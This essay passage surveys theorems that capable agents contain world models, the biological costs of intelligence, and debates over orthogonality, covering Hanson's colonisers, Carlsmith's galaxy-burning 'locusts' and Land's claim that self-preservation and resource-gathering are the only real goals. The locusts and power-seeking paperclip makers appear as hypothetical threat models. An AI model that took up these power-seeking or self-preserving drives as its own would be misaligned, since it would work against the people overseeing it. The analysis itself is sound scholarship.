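The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all end with the next step. If one door opens 30 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, an agent that wants to get through in one attempt picks the first door. It would do the same if the figures were 90 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on the size of any single probability. Over many attempts, the agent has to compare the likely number of successes with r, so it needs to know roughly how large the probability is.

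They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n.

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the world's probabilities, but it doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it plans. Similarly, we can work out trains' average speeds from a railway timetable if we know the distances, even though the timetable doesn't list the speeds.

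An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt concerns agents that cope with changes to their environment rather than with new goals. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that such an agent has to know what influences the thing it is trying to control, what influences those influences, and so on. This takes more knowledge than handling new goals does. In a house where a lamp and a fan always come on together, an agent can plan without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan or the reverse. If an electrician cut one of the wires, the agent would need to know which circuit powers the other.

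### Random, half-blind and uneven agents

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that pressed red or blue at random would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

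The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true state of the world, even if the agent can't see it, and have no time limit. After pressing the button, an agent can therefore do as well as possible by wandering at random until it happens to have tried the door often enough, and it may succeed without knowing that it has. Only the choice of button requires any knowledge. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized, as slow animals and companies nearly always are. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world.

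In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that a suboptimal agent that looks only at the present state will violate any regret bound with δ below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. This is roughly because losses compound. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each subgoal does only 37 per cent as well as possible over 100 subgoals, and less than 1 per cent as well over 500. A theorem that requires uniform competence over very long plans therefore applies to few real agents.

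They propose testing an agent's knowledge one piece at a time. An agent that shops on the web has to get a few steps right, such as logging in and choosing the correct item, but can be quite wrong about the rest of the site. If it does well on goals that isolate one of these steps, its implied estimate for that step must be accurate. The test compares this estimate with the true probability, so it can check what an agent knows but not discover facts about the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) likewise proves that agents that can carry out instructions given in language must have partial world models. In tabletop robotics tasks, these partial models earned higher rewards than full ones.

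*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average. Suppose an agent bets on events that it could predict with 70 per cent accuracy. A wrong bet, on the less likely outcome, wins 30 per cent of the time instead of 70, a relative loss of 57 per cent. If the agent's average loss is only 2 per cent, it can make the wrong bet at most about 3.5 per cent of the time, so something inside it must distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The same argument applies to memory. If two past situations look identical now but call for opposite bets, an agent that has forgotten which one occurred will do badly in at least one of them.

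Nayebi also proves a form of structural convergence. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same set of tests, and their memories make no distinctions that the tests don't require, then each memory state of one agent corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other. If the right answer to a question depends on lasting conditions, such as whether predators are nearby, both agents must keep track of those conditions, which Nayebi compares to the role of emotions in animals. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that successful minds are alike inside. It shows that the agents distinguish the same situations, but not that they store or use that information in the same way. It also assumes that agents remember only what the tests require, whereas real brains remember much more.

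### From theorems to evolution

Selection might not produce agents competent enough for these theorems to apply, because the benefit of a more accurate model shrinks as the model improves. Suppose a door opens 26 per cent of the time. With r at 2, a robot that believes the figure is 25 per cent chooses the wrong button, but its chance of success falls only from 50.4 to 49.6 per cent. With r at 1, a robot that believes the figure is 15 per cent also chooses wrongly, and its chance falls from 78 to 22 per cent. Selection should therefore remove large errors quickly and small ones slowly, if at all. As with Alchian's firms, a lineage needs only a better model than its rivals.

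The theorems also require a wide range of tasks, and many successful organisms face only a narrow range. Wentworth observes that animals that stay in one place don't usually evolve brains, and would like a theorem to explain why. Richens and colleagues suggest that some animals may have needed world models to find their way around, if a single mistake could kill them. That could explain world models without the complicated social lives or uncertain food supplies that other theories credit. The theorem makes this suggestion plausible, but it is not evidence that our ancestors faced such tasks.

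Even where selection requires a world model, there may be many ways to build one. In *Clarifying the agent like structure problem*, Wentworth asks for a proof that any system which reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. One commenter replied with a way to convert an agent that first models the world and then plans into one that mixes the two steps. The new agent eventually arrives at the same plan without storing an overall model. It would generally need more computation, and the commenter suggested trying to prove that the most efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate.

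The same commenter imagined a computer that sends out simple robots every day to collect a resource, and copies the most successful ones for the next day. The robots improve, but it is hard to find a world model anywhere in the system. To save time, an engineer could train a program to predict how well each design would do, and then search for designs it predicts will do well. The system would then have an obvious world model.

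### What the theorems leave free

None of these results determines what an agent wants for its own sake. The coherence theorems allow any utility function, and in the Gooder Regulator Theorem the task comes from outside the agent. In the world-model theorem the goal is an input to the policy, so the same robot will aim to open the door few times or many times, depending on what it is asked to do. Its knowledge of the door is equally useful for either goal.

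This freedom is partly assumed, because the proofs start by treating an agent's goal as separate from its knowledge. They therefore can't be evidence that evolved or trained minds keep the two separate. They are better evidence that an agent with many different subgoals will need much the same knowledge whatever its terminal goal is.

Agents with a single fixed goal can differ more. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) is about agents that maximise a reward that depends on the state of the world. In an environment with n states and m actions, an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that is not the same in every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment consists of 1,900 separate probabilities. The optimal policies of a paperclip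 maker and a diamond maker in the same world would each contain that amount of information about it, but not necessarily the same information.

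## When selection favours cheaper minds or several kinds of agent

The theorems about world models leave out the energy and time an agent needs to build and consult one. The agent can't use those same resources for growth. If the extra knowledge benefits the agent less than using the resources elsewhere would, selection favours an agent that does without it.

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace argued that competition favours agents that value intelligence for its own sake. In the 2026 debate over it, a commenter objected that all thinking uses up free energy, so selection works against detailed world models, long deliberation and any other form of intelligence whose benefits don't make up for the energy it uses. The commenter thought this might explain why animals aren't very rational and why evolution took so long to produce humans. More intelligence has sometimes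 opened up a new supply of energy, but when the supply is fixed, the most competitive arrangement of matter often isn't the smartest one.

If physics limits what technology can do, the new supplies will eventually run out. The universe might then fill with what this commenter called locusts, the least intelligent probes that can still copy themselves from star to star. The commenter called this an absorbing state, which a process can enter but not leave.

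### How much intelligence pays

A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let i be an agent's intelligence, on a scale where 0 means that it doesn't think at all, and suppose that its resources grow each period by the fraction

g(i) = b·i/(1 + i) − c·i.

Here b is the most that intelligence could ever bring in and c is the cost of each unit of it. The benefit has diminishing returns: an agent with i = 1 gets half of b, and one with i = 4 gets four fifths. The cost rises steadily. Growth is fastest where one more unit of intelligence would add exactly what it costs, which is where b/(1 + i)² = c. The best level is therefore

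i* = √(b/c) − 1.

With b = 1 and c = 0.04, the best level is 4. It falls to 1 if b falls to 0.16, and to 0 if b is no larger than c. The table gives the growth per period at several levels, with c fixed at 0.04.

| Intelligence | Growth when b = 1 | Growth when b = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 46% | 4% |
| 4 | 64% | −3.2% |
| 9 | 54% | −21.6% |
| 24 | 0% | −80.6% |

An agent with the best mind for the richer surroundings would slowly lose its resources in the poorer ones, where a simpler agent would still grow. Small errors in the level of intelligence matter much less. When b is 1, an agent with i = 5 grows by 63.3 per cent a period, compared with 64 per cent at the best level, and would take about 170 periods to fall to half the resources of a rival at that level.

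The best level depends only on the ratio of b to c, so lowering c favours more thinking. If c falls from 0.04 to 0.01 while b stays at 1, the best level rises from 4 to 9. For intelligence to keep rising without limit, the ratio has to quadruple each time 1 + i doubles. The commenter expects it to stop rising eventually. The model can't settle whether it will. It also assumes diminishing returns; if the benefit instead rose in proportion to intelligence, and faster than the cost, there would be no best level.

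### What animals pay for larger brains and faster learning

Biologists have tested the benefits and drawbacks by breeding animals for cognitive traits. The best-known experiment used guppies. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the method. The researchers began with three separate groups of 75 breeding pairs. They could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches first. They then ranked the parents by brain weight relative to body length and bred the next generation from the offspring of the top and bottom quarters. This gave them three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

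After two generations, the relative brain sizes of the two kinds of line differed by 9 per cent, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 per cent, and the large-brained fish had 11.9 per cent more neurons.

The larger brains helped with some tasks. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues found that large-brained females did better in a learning test. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), they defend that finding against critics who doubted that it showed an effect of brain size on learning. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female more quickly. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning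 test* reports no link between brain size and learning in 96 females from the seventh generation, in a test where the rewarded choice keeps switching.

The drawbacks of larger brains are harder to determine. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* lists the brain among the vertebrate organs that use the most energy, and cites the guppy lines among several cases where larger brains led to reductions in other energy-intensive tissues. It also reports that the same change in brain size affected the survival of females but not males.

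The speed of the guppies' response is indirect evidence that larger brains have disadvantages. Two generations are too few for many new mutations, so the wild population must already have contained heritable differences in brain size. If larger brains had always been advantageous in the wild, selection should have made them common long before anyone bred for them. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* sets out the usual explanation, the expensive tissue hypothesis, which holds that a larger brain is worth growing only where the environment rewards cognition enough.

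Experiments on learning support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps (wasps whose young grow inside other insects) that researchers had bred to learn associations quickly. Under comfortable laboratory conditions, these wasps lived as long as ordinary ones, stored as much fat and had as many offspring. But once the researchers stopped selecting for learning, the ability gradually declined, and faster than in lines where they had only relaxed the selection. The researchers took this as a sign of a small constitutive cost, which an animal bears for having an ability whether or not it uses it. Other studies have found larger costs.

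Fruit flies also differ in how well they learn, and Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, note that laboratory evolution has shown that some of these differences are genetic. If better learning were always an advantage, selection would tend to use up this variation. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence of consistent behavioral differences?* mentions grasshoppers that learned better and grew faster as a result, but it also lists drawbacks besides energy use, such as the time an animal spends gathering information and the danger from predators while it does so.

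In reply to the objection, lumpenspace said that the commenter had confused intelligence with constant thinking, and that an agent wants the capacity to think hard if it needs to. This accounts for the resources that deliberation uses, but not for those needed to maintain the capacity, since an animal has to feed its brain even when it has nothing to work out. Software may have an advantage here, because a stored program uses hardly any energy until it runs.

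### Whether intelligence pays for itself

Another participant in the debate replied that intelligence uses energy but also helps agents obtain it. On Earth, the species that thinks most controls most of the available resources, so the participant argued that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who expects simpler agents to win. In the model, this means that intelligence raises b.

Humans are good evidence that intelligence can do this, but they are one species and a recent one. Large brains were rare for hundreds of millions of years. Another suggestion in the debate was that brains have sharply diminishing returns until a species becomes social, because an animal that can't learn from others has to invent everything itself. Nick Land's explanation for the rarity is that genes can't easily keep a powerful mind working to spread them. There is more evidence for the explanation that large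 brains have biological drawbacks, since the experiments on guppies and wasps address those drawbacks directly.

A commenter on lumpenspace's essay offered ants as a counterexample. Ants are very successful because they suit their particular surroundings, even though DNA limits them to slow evolution. Small artificial agents could reproduce using almost no resources and copy useful mechanisms from one another, so a huge and varied population of them might beat a few very clever agents. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That is probably true of most ants, though people have often failed to get rid of unwanted insects.

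A fixed supply doesn't always favour simple agents, either. Suppose two agents compete for a resource worth 1, and each gets a share in proportion to its intelligence. An agent with intelligence i, facing a rival with intelligence j, ends up with

i/(i + j) − 0.04·i.

If the rival's intelligence is 1, this is the formula from before, and the best reply is 4. But the rival's lineage can evolve too. The best reply to 4 is 6, and the best reply to 6 is about 6.25, where the escalation stops. Each agent then gets half the resource and uses 0.25 to run its mind, leaving 0.25. If both had stayed at 1, each would have had 0.46. Selection made both agents more intelligent and left them with less, although the supply stayed fixed. Whether a fixed supply favours locusts therefore depends on how much thinking helps an agent take resources from others, as well as how much it helps find new ones.

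### When no single type wins

Someone in the debate over lumpenspace's essay also suggested that, because thinking takes resources, the result is an ecosystem of agents at many levels of intelligence. On this view, a group that sent out the most probes would still lose a war if its strategy was bad, so the winning groups would combine simple agents that need few resources with very intelligent ones. *Orthogonality is expensive* reaches a similar view by considering the resources that generality requires. An agent that could pursue any goal would have to learn about everything, while a specialist can ignore whatever doesn't affect its task. Depending on how steep that trade-off is, the future might hold one general system, several of them, or many specialists.

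Selection can maintain such a mixture when fitness is *frequency-dependent*, meaning that a type's success depends on how common each type is. Suppose thinkers work everything out for themselves and have a fitness of 1.10. Copiers save effort by imitating others, and their fitness is 1.04 + 0.12q, where q is the share of thinkers in the population. Either type spreads when it is rare, because a lone copier has a fitness of 1.16 among thinkers with 1.10, and a lone thinker has 1.10 among copiers with 1.04. The population settles at half of each, where both have a fitness of 1.10, so average fitness is the same as when everyone was a thinker.

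With three types, the population may never settle. For example, it might contain builders, who reinvest everything, guards, who spend some of their resources on defence, and raiders, who live by robbery. Builders outgrow guards because they spend nothing on defence, guards defeat raiders, and raiders rob builders. Suppose each type's fitness is 1, plus a tenth of the population share of the type it beats, minus a tenth of the population share of the type that beats it.

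If builders hold 60 per cent of resources and guards and raiders hold 20 per cent each, builders have a fitness of 1.00, guards 0.96 and raiders 1.04. Raiders gain at first, but as they become common the guards do better, and then the builders again. Average fitness is 1 at every stage. By Fisher's theorem, the direct effect of selection in the first period is to raise average fitness by 0.064 per cent. But the new mix, with more raiders and fewer guards, lowers the builders' fitness and slightly raises that of the other two types. The net loss from this change exactly cancels the gain.

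In this version the swings slowly widen, and in a finite population one type would eventually die out. The type it used to beat would then take over. If the guards disappeared, for example, nothing would stop the raiders. If winners gained enough more than losers lost, the swings would shrink instead and all three types would last.

Cycles like this undermine the idea that agents can be ranked from less to more effective. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is any single measure of competitiveness, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The ranking can also change with the environment, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. There may therefore be no single type for a population to converge on, however long selection continues.

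### Hanson's colonisers

Robin Hanson's model of space colonisation is an extreme case in which selection does produce one way of behaving, at least at the front. In Hanson (1998), *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists send out seeds, which land at oases such as stars, grow there, and launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. The average number of successful descendants per colony, while empty oases are plentiful, is

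G = R/(C·A),

where R is the resources that the colony has accumulated for launching seeds, C is the price of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

If each colony at the front can launch a million seeds and one in 100,000 survives, then G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, is 10. A colony could then launch its seeds earlier, with fewer resources, and still leave more than one descendant. Its descendants would pull ahead of the others and become the new front. The same reasoning applies as long as G is above 1, so the front is stable only when each colony leaves an average of one surviving seed. The colonists there use up the resources of one oasis after another without growing in number.

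Losses on this scale make toughness very valuable. If each seed has the same chance of destruction per mile, halving that chance turns a survival rate of one in a trillion into one in a million. A colony should therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed. The same calculation would apply to a seed's mind. Extra intelligence could justify using many more resources, but only if it helped the seed survive or grow faster.

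Colonists behind the front behave differently. Random delays make some lineages fall back into regions where rivals already hold many of the oases. There, each generation waits longer before launching and cares less about being near the front. Stragglers still hurry to catch up, and some oases stay empty because they grow too slowly to be worth a stop. So even with the same technology and preferences everywhere, colonies in the model behave differently depending on where they are.

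The result needs colonists whose values differ or can mutate, colonies free to act on those values, and enough time for selection to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short steps, allowing many generations of selection. Probes that flew directly to distant galaxies would go through few generations, so competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour at a crucial time, because biologists' predictions rely on uncoordinated competition.

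Hanson also left out what might follow the pioneers. A correspondent suggested that mutations would turn some of them into squatters, who would settle in the places the pioneers had passed through. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson found this plausible but was unsure how much such colonists would mutate. If they did mutate, fast and wasteful colonists could dominate the front while slower ones held most of the space behind it.

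### Competing with agents that only spread

Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why the race might destroy what people value. One is that racing can leave everybody worse off. Two civilisations that want to use the stars might each burn them for speed, although both would prefer to go slower. They have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology may help them keep it. That would work even between people and a paperclip maker, because neither can use a burnt galaxy.

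Carlsmith's locusts, like Shulman's, want only to spread, so they have no reason to agree. If burning a whole galaxy made the trip to the next one 1 per cent faster, a locust would burn it, and its rivals would have to do the same or fall behind. Shulman's patient colonists could match that speed, but they could keep what they had won only if defence took few resources. If attackers have the advantage in space, the locusts' neighbours face an arms race that suits only the locusts. Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage. One commenter on the talk put the chance that they would at perhaps 80 per cent, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about a fifth of the future's value.

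Agents with good values could be at a disadvantage even without locusts. They may refuse to lie or steal, or have frail humans to protect. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering, which they would count as a loss and a rival might not. An agent that doesn't stop to consider whether it is making a mistake can also move faster than one that does. Patience removes the disadvantage of having to postpone a goal, but it doesn't remove these disadvantages, which all come from wanting particular things.

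Carlsmith's locusts aren't necessarily simple. They have to build spaceships, and they will probably need to be intelligent if they meet intelligent opponents. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence could just release a blight in every galaxy. Carlsmith accepted that something like this might persist as a local optimum, but thought that a lot of competition would eventually favour solving new problems quickly. This resembles the contest between two agents who divide a fixed resource. Carlsmith worries most about superintelligent locusts, because their rivals couldn't rely on being smarter.

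It's also unclear how bleak a world of locusts would be. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, intelligent locusts would be conscious. They might form a changing ecosystem instead of copies of one design. Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that pleasure or kindness to the weak would survive, and thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly turn out very badly.

An agent that wants resources partly for their own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that wants them only as a means, and its descendants may gain more by caring slightly less about anything else. This pressure towards agents that care only about resources can begin without anyone designing such an agent.

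## Whether useful means become final ends

Nick Land thinks that final goals always begin as means. In *Against Orthogonality*, which Pollack quotes, Land writes: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy means overgrowth. Eating helped animals survive, for example, so they evolved an appetite for food itself.

Land draws the much stronger conclusion from this that the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, are the only real purposes. Land's opponents already agree that almost any goal requires these drives. If nature has never produced any other kind of goal, and there is no source of goals outside nature, then no other kind exists. Land also claims that an intelligence bent on improving itself will outcompete one that serves some outside goal.

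Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible, since altruism and loyalty may have spread because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But Pollack calls it a statement of faith to say that a search for purposes outside nature must fail. A simpler problem is that a goal's origin doesn't determine what it is a goal for now. Even if a love of music first spread because it helped people find mates, a composer who doesn't want a mate can still love music.

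Land's essay *Will-to-Think* applies the argument to a well-known thought experiment. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die, which illustrates why agents protect their present goals. Land imagines a different pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing this pill is self-defeating, because Gandhi has no better guide to doing right than intelligence. Land also thinks people who refuse will lose to people who accept. A critic replied that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first study which ways of thinking tend to reach correct answers to philosophical questions.

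### Keeping a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops the part of Land's argument about competition. It mainly argues against the idea that an intelligence that repeatedly reflects on and improves itself would probably keep a crude goal it happened to pick up in training.

The argument starts from the work that such loyalty requires. lumpenspace lists five things a very capable paperclip maker would have to do:

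- learn enough science and strategy to beat its rivals
- keep the idea of a paperclip coherent while its other concepts change
- go on treating paperclips as a final goal after learning that the goal was an accident
- reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
- defend itself against rivals that pursue power and intelligence directly

The second item needs explaining. People know what paperclips are well enough to buy and use them. An agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics would have to work out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips, and do so again whenever its theory of physics changed. lumpenspace expects this translation to put the agent at a disadvantage against rivals that don't need it.

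Those rivals would also have to learn science and defend themselves. "Intelligence" and "power" are concepts too, and vaguer ones than "paperclip". An agent that wanted more intelligence would have to decide whether a faster copy of itself counts, or a larger memory, or a merger with a rival. Better knowledge can also make an old concept easier to apply. For example, chemistry gave jewellers better tests for gold without making them stop wanting it.

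The difference would have to come from reflection, if agents tend to give up a goal when they discover that its origin was accidental. Some human goals do seem to weaken in this way, but parents can learn that natural selection explains their love for their children and go on loving them just as much. A desire for intelligence would also have an accidental origin, so an agent that gave up goals for that reason would have to give up this one too.

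### Intelligence in every niche

lumpenspace's next step is that intelligence helps almost everywhere. A claw is useful in a few kinds of surroundings, but intelligence is useful in many, and an agent can use it to improve its own ways of adapting. A system that just fills the universe with copies of one thing has stopped improving, so lumpenspace expects better systems to overrun it.

Intelligence may not always be worth the energy it uses, as the experiments on guppies suggest. Even if it were, this would only show that successful agents have intelligence and use it, not that they value it for its own sake. Cats can use their claws to catch mice without valuing claws for their own sake.

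lumpenspace then cites human culture as evidence. Humans still have a sweet tooth and a sex drive, yet they also build particle colliders and rockets. A sceptic might compare a rocket to a peacock's tail and say it expresses an old drive for status in a new form. lumpenspace accepts this and thinks it supports the argument, because an urge to explore the next valley became a project to map radiation from the early universe, and a desire for status led some people to abstract mathematics. lumpenspace concludes that goals become more general as intelligence grows.

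This is fair evidence that goals don't stay literal, but much weaker evidence that they converge. lumpenspace's own examples include monasteries, concern for animals, affection for fictional characters and people who ruin their lives over chess. These pursuits differ widely, and several use time and money that people could have spent on becoming more intelligent. Humans also share most of their genes and much of their history, so even close agreement among them would be weak evidence about minds that started differently.

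### What would count against the argument

lumpenspace names five observations that would be evidence against the essay's view:

- Increasingly capable AI models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general interest in keeping their options open.
- In complex environments, agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
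- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AI systems.
- A single dominant agent locks in a crude goal before selection can act on it.

Most of these observations concern whether goals are stable. Unstable goals would count against empirical orthogonality, but they wouldn't show that goals converge, since a paperclip maker might come to prefer staples or music. The observation about competition comes closest to testing the whole argument, but it leaves out the most important rival, an agent that pursues a narrow goal flexibly and patiently.

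### When a means and an end lead to the same conduct

Suppose one agent wants power for its own sake, while another wants paperclips and plans to gain power first and make paperclips later. While both gather power, they do the same things and have the same fitness. lumpenspace grants that a paperclip maker could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but replies that its motives also have to survive reflection, new concepts and surprises.

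Jessica Taylor, a researcher who sympathises with much of Land's work, expects two such agents to behave alike for a very long time. In Taylor's example, an AI that values humanity's interests and a paperclip maximiser would agree about harvesting the Sun's energy and sending probes across the galaxy. They might not disagree about anything important for millions of years, until they had to decide what to build.

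Selection can separate the two agents only if holding the goal of making paperclips slows growth. If holding that goal reduces growth by a fraction c each period, the paperclip maker's resources shrink relative to its rival's roughly as e^(−ct), as the statue maker's did. The table shows how long this takes.

| Loss per period | Periods until the ratio halves | Periods until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
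| 1% | 69 | 458 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 46,049 |
| One part in a million | 693,000 | 4.6 million |
| One part in a trillion | 693 billion | 4.6 trillion |

Shulman guessed that an extra instruction would slow a space probe by one part in a trillion. If a goal's only drawback is the memory it takes up, selection could hardly remove it before the contest ended. lumpenspace argues that the loss is larger but gives no figure, and nobody seems to have measured it. The question is therefore what else could slow the paperclip maker down.

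Working out what counts as a paperclip needn't slow down an agent that wants to make them by much. It can store its original description of a paperclip and interpret it once, when it is ready to start production, instead of every period. Making paperclips early is a burden because they use up resources and are no help in a war, which is the point of the title *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*. A patient agent avoids this by waiting to make them.

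Mistakes about when to stop waiting could matter more. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each period of wrongly deciding that the contest is over, and wastes a tenth of its resources whenever it does, it loses an average of 0.01 per cent of its resources per period. This would halve its relative resources in about 7,000 periods. An agent that wants power for its own sake would never make this mistake, because it has nothing else to use its power for.

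The paperclip maker also has to check that each new version of itself still wants paperclips. An agent that wanted more intelligence in the world, no matter whose, could skip this check. But it would also have little reason to keep its resources from a more intelligent rival, and agents that give away their resources don't win contests. An agent that wanted power for itself would have to check its successors about as carefully as the paperclip maker.

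Valuing intelligence for its own sake has a drawback too. In the earlier model where an agent grew fastest with an intelligence of 4, an agent that valued intelligence enough to reach 5 would lose about 0.4 per cent a period relative to one that stopped at 4. A patient paperclip maker would stop at 4, because more intelligence would mean fewer paperclips in the end. Selection works against a love of intelligence that makes an agent think more than is useful, and it can't favour one that never changes what the agent does.

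The one remaining advantage of loving intelligence is that it can make up for poor foresight. An agent that can't work out when learning will be useful may do better if it enjoys learning, as curious animals seem to. An agent gains less from wanting useful things for their own sake as its foresight improves.

### Losing a goal by accident

A lineage could also lose its goal without any selection against it. Suppose in each period, 1 in 1,000 of the paperclip makers' descendants stops caring about paperclips but keeps gathering power. After 1,000 periods, only about 37 per cent would still want paperclips, even if the goal had never put any of them at a disadvantage. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term.

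Such errors would make ends converge only if they turned paperclip makers into power seekers more often than the reverse. That is plausible, because a random error is more likely to break an instruction than to create one. But an agent can catch such a break by keeping redundant copies of its instructions, and a paperclip maker would have good reason to do so. Errors that changed the goal instead of deleting it would make agents less alike.

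### Hunger, sex and contraception

Natural selection has turned some means into ends. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains how, using the psychologist Donald T. Campbell's idea of a *vicarious selector*, a mechanism inside an organism that rejects bad actions before they can kill it. An animal can spit out a bitter berry without knowing anything about poison. It inherited its dislike of bitter food from ancestors that were more likely to survive because they avoided poisonous berries.

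Simple selectors respond to what is happening now. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food or more poison. Others respond to what might happen, so a person who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain of stepping into it and walk around it. Heylighen stresses that evolution never combined these selectors into a single score. For example, someone who is hungry eats freely and later, when less hungry, remembers wanting to lose weight. An animal approaching food may run away when it hears a twig crack.

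People can pursue an end without the result that caused it to evolve. The desire for sex spread because sex led to offspring, but people who use contraception satisfy that desire while deliberately preventing offspring. If humans had evolved reproductive success as their one general end, they would want as many descendants as possible, and very few people do.

Selection may still favor wanting children for their own sake. If this desire is partly heritable, people who have it will tend to leave more descendants, now that sex alone no longer reliably leads to children, and the desire could spread. But it would be one more specific end, alongside hunger and the desire for sex, and there is no obvious reason it would bring a love of power or intelligence with it.

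Evolution produced specific ends because no organism could calculate how each possible action would affect its fitness. Heylighen compares this to chess, where 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A taste for sweet food gives an animal a quick answer that is usually good enough. Land is therefore right that nature turns means into ends, but there are many such ends, and they reflect the limited foresight of the animals that have them. An agent that could plan well would have less need of such ends and could keep treating its means as means.

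Heylighen also rejects orthogonality, because knowledge and values evolved together. Animals notice what matters to them and ignore most of the rest. But Heylighen's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Land's. A mind with one overriding goal would have too many possibilities to consider, so it could never carry out a plan as broad as removing every obstacle to making paperclips. Heylighen expects a truly flexible intelligence to have many values that limit one another.

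Heylighen's argument about too many possibilities doesn't rule out a single final goal. Chess programs have only the goal of winning, and they beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they use rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine. A paperclip maker could do the same. The argument does show that any capable agent needs many local guides to action. Whether those guides become ends in their own right depends on how the agent came about. Heylighen thinks today's AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate because people select them for usefulness, but that selection doesn't by itself determine what motives training produces.

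### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor agrees with Land that greater intelligence changes an agent's values, but doubts that it would lead every agent to the same ones. Taylor calls this view *obliqueness*, a name from the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose a paperclip maker and a diamond maker both keep learning and reflecting for a very long time. If strong orthogonality is true, each can keep its goal without special difficulty. If diagonality is true, they will end up wanting the same thing. If obliqueness is true, both goals will change, but they may still differ at the end.

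Taylor argues against diagonality on the grounds that reason leaves some goals and beliefs open. Expected utility theory allows any utility function, and it doesn't determine what to believe about questions that no evidence could settle. An ideal paperclip maximiser also seems coherent, and Taylor thinks that those who make a claim as strong as diagonality should have to justify it.

The case against strong orthogonality begins with agents that have limited computing power. A simple agent can't calculate expected utility in a complicated world, so its preferences will often be inconsistent. As it becomes more intelligent, it can find and remove the inconsistencies, and one reason to do so is that rivals could exploit them. Its preferences therefore change. This shows that preferences converge in structure, by becoming more orderly, but it doesn't show what the agent will prefer.

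Taylor also argues that the line between beliefs and values is less clear than it looks. Suppose Dan thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to him if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 0 and 5. The expected values are 4 for taking it and 2.5 for leaving it. Eve thinks that rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but she values each outcome in the rain half as much as Dan does. Her expected values are about 2.67 and 1.67, two thirds of his.

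The same ratio would hold for any other choice that depended on the weather, so Dan and Eve will always choose alike. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell whether they differed in their beliefs, their values or neither. Everyone agrees that intelligence affects beliefs, and if the same conduct fits many combinations of beliefs and values, Taylor doubts that values can be wholly independent of intelligence. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about computing power. It would have little force against an agent whose designers could look inside it and find its goal in a separate file.

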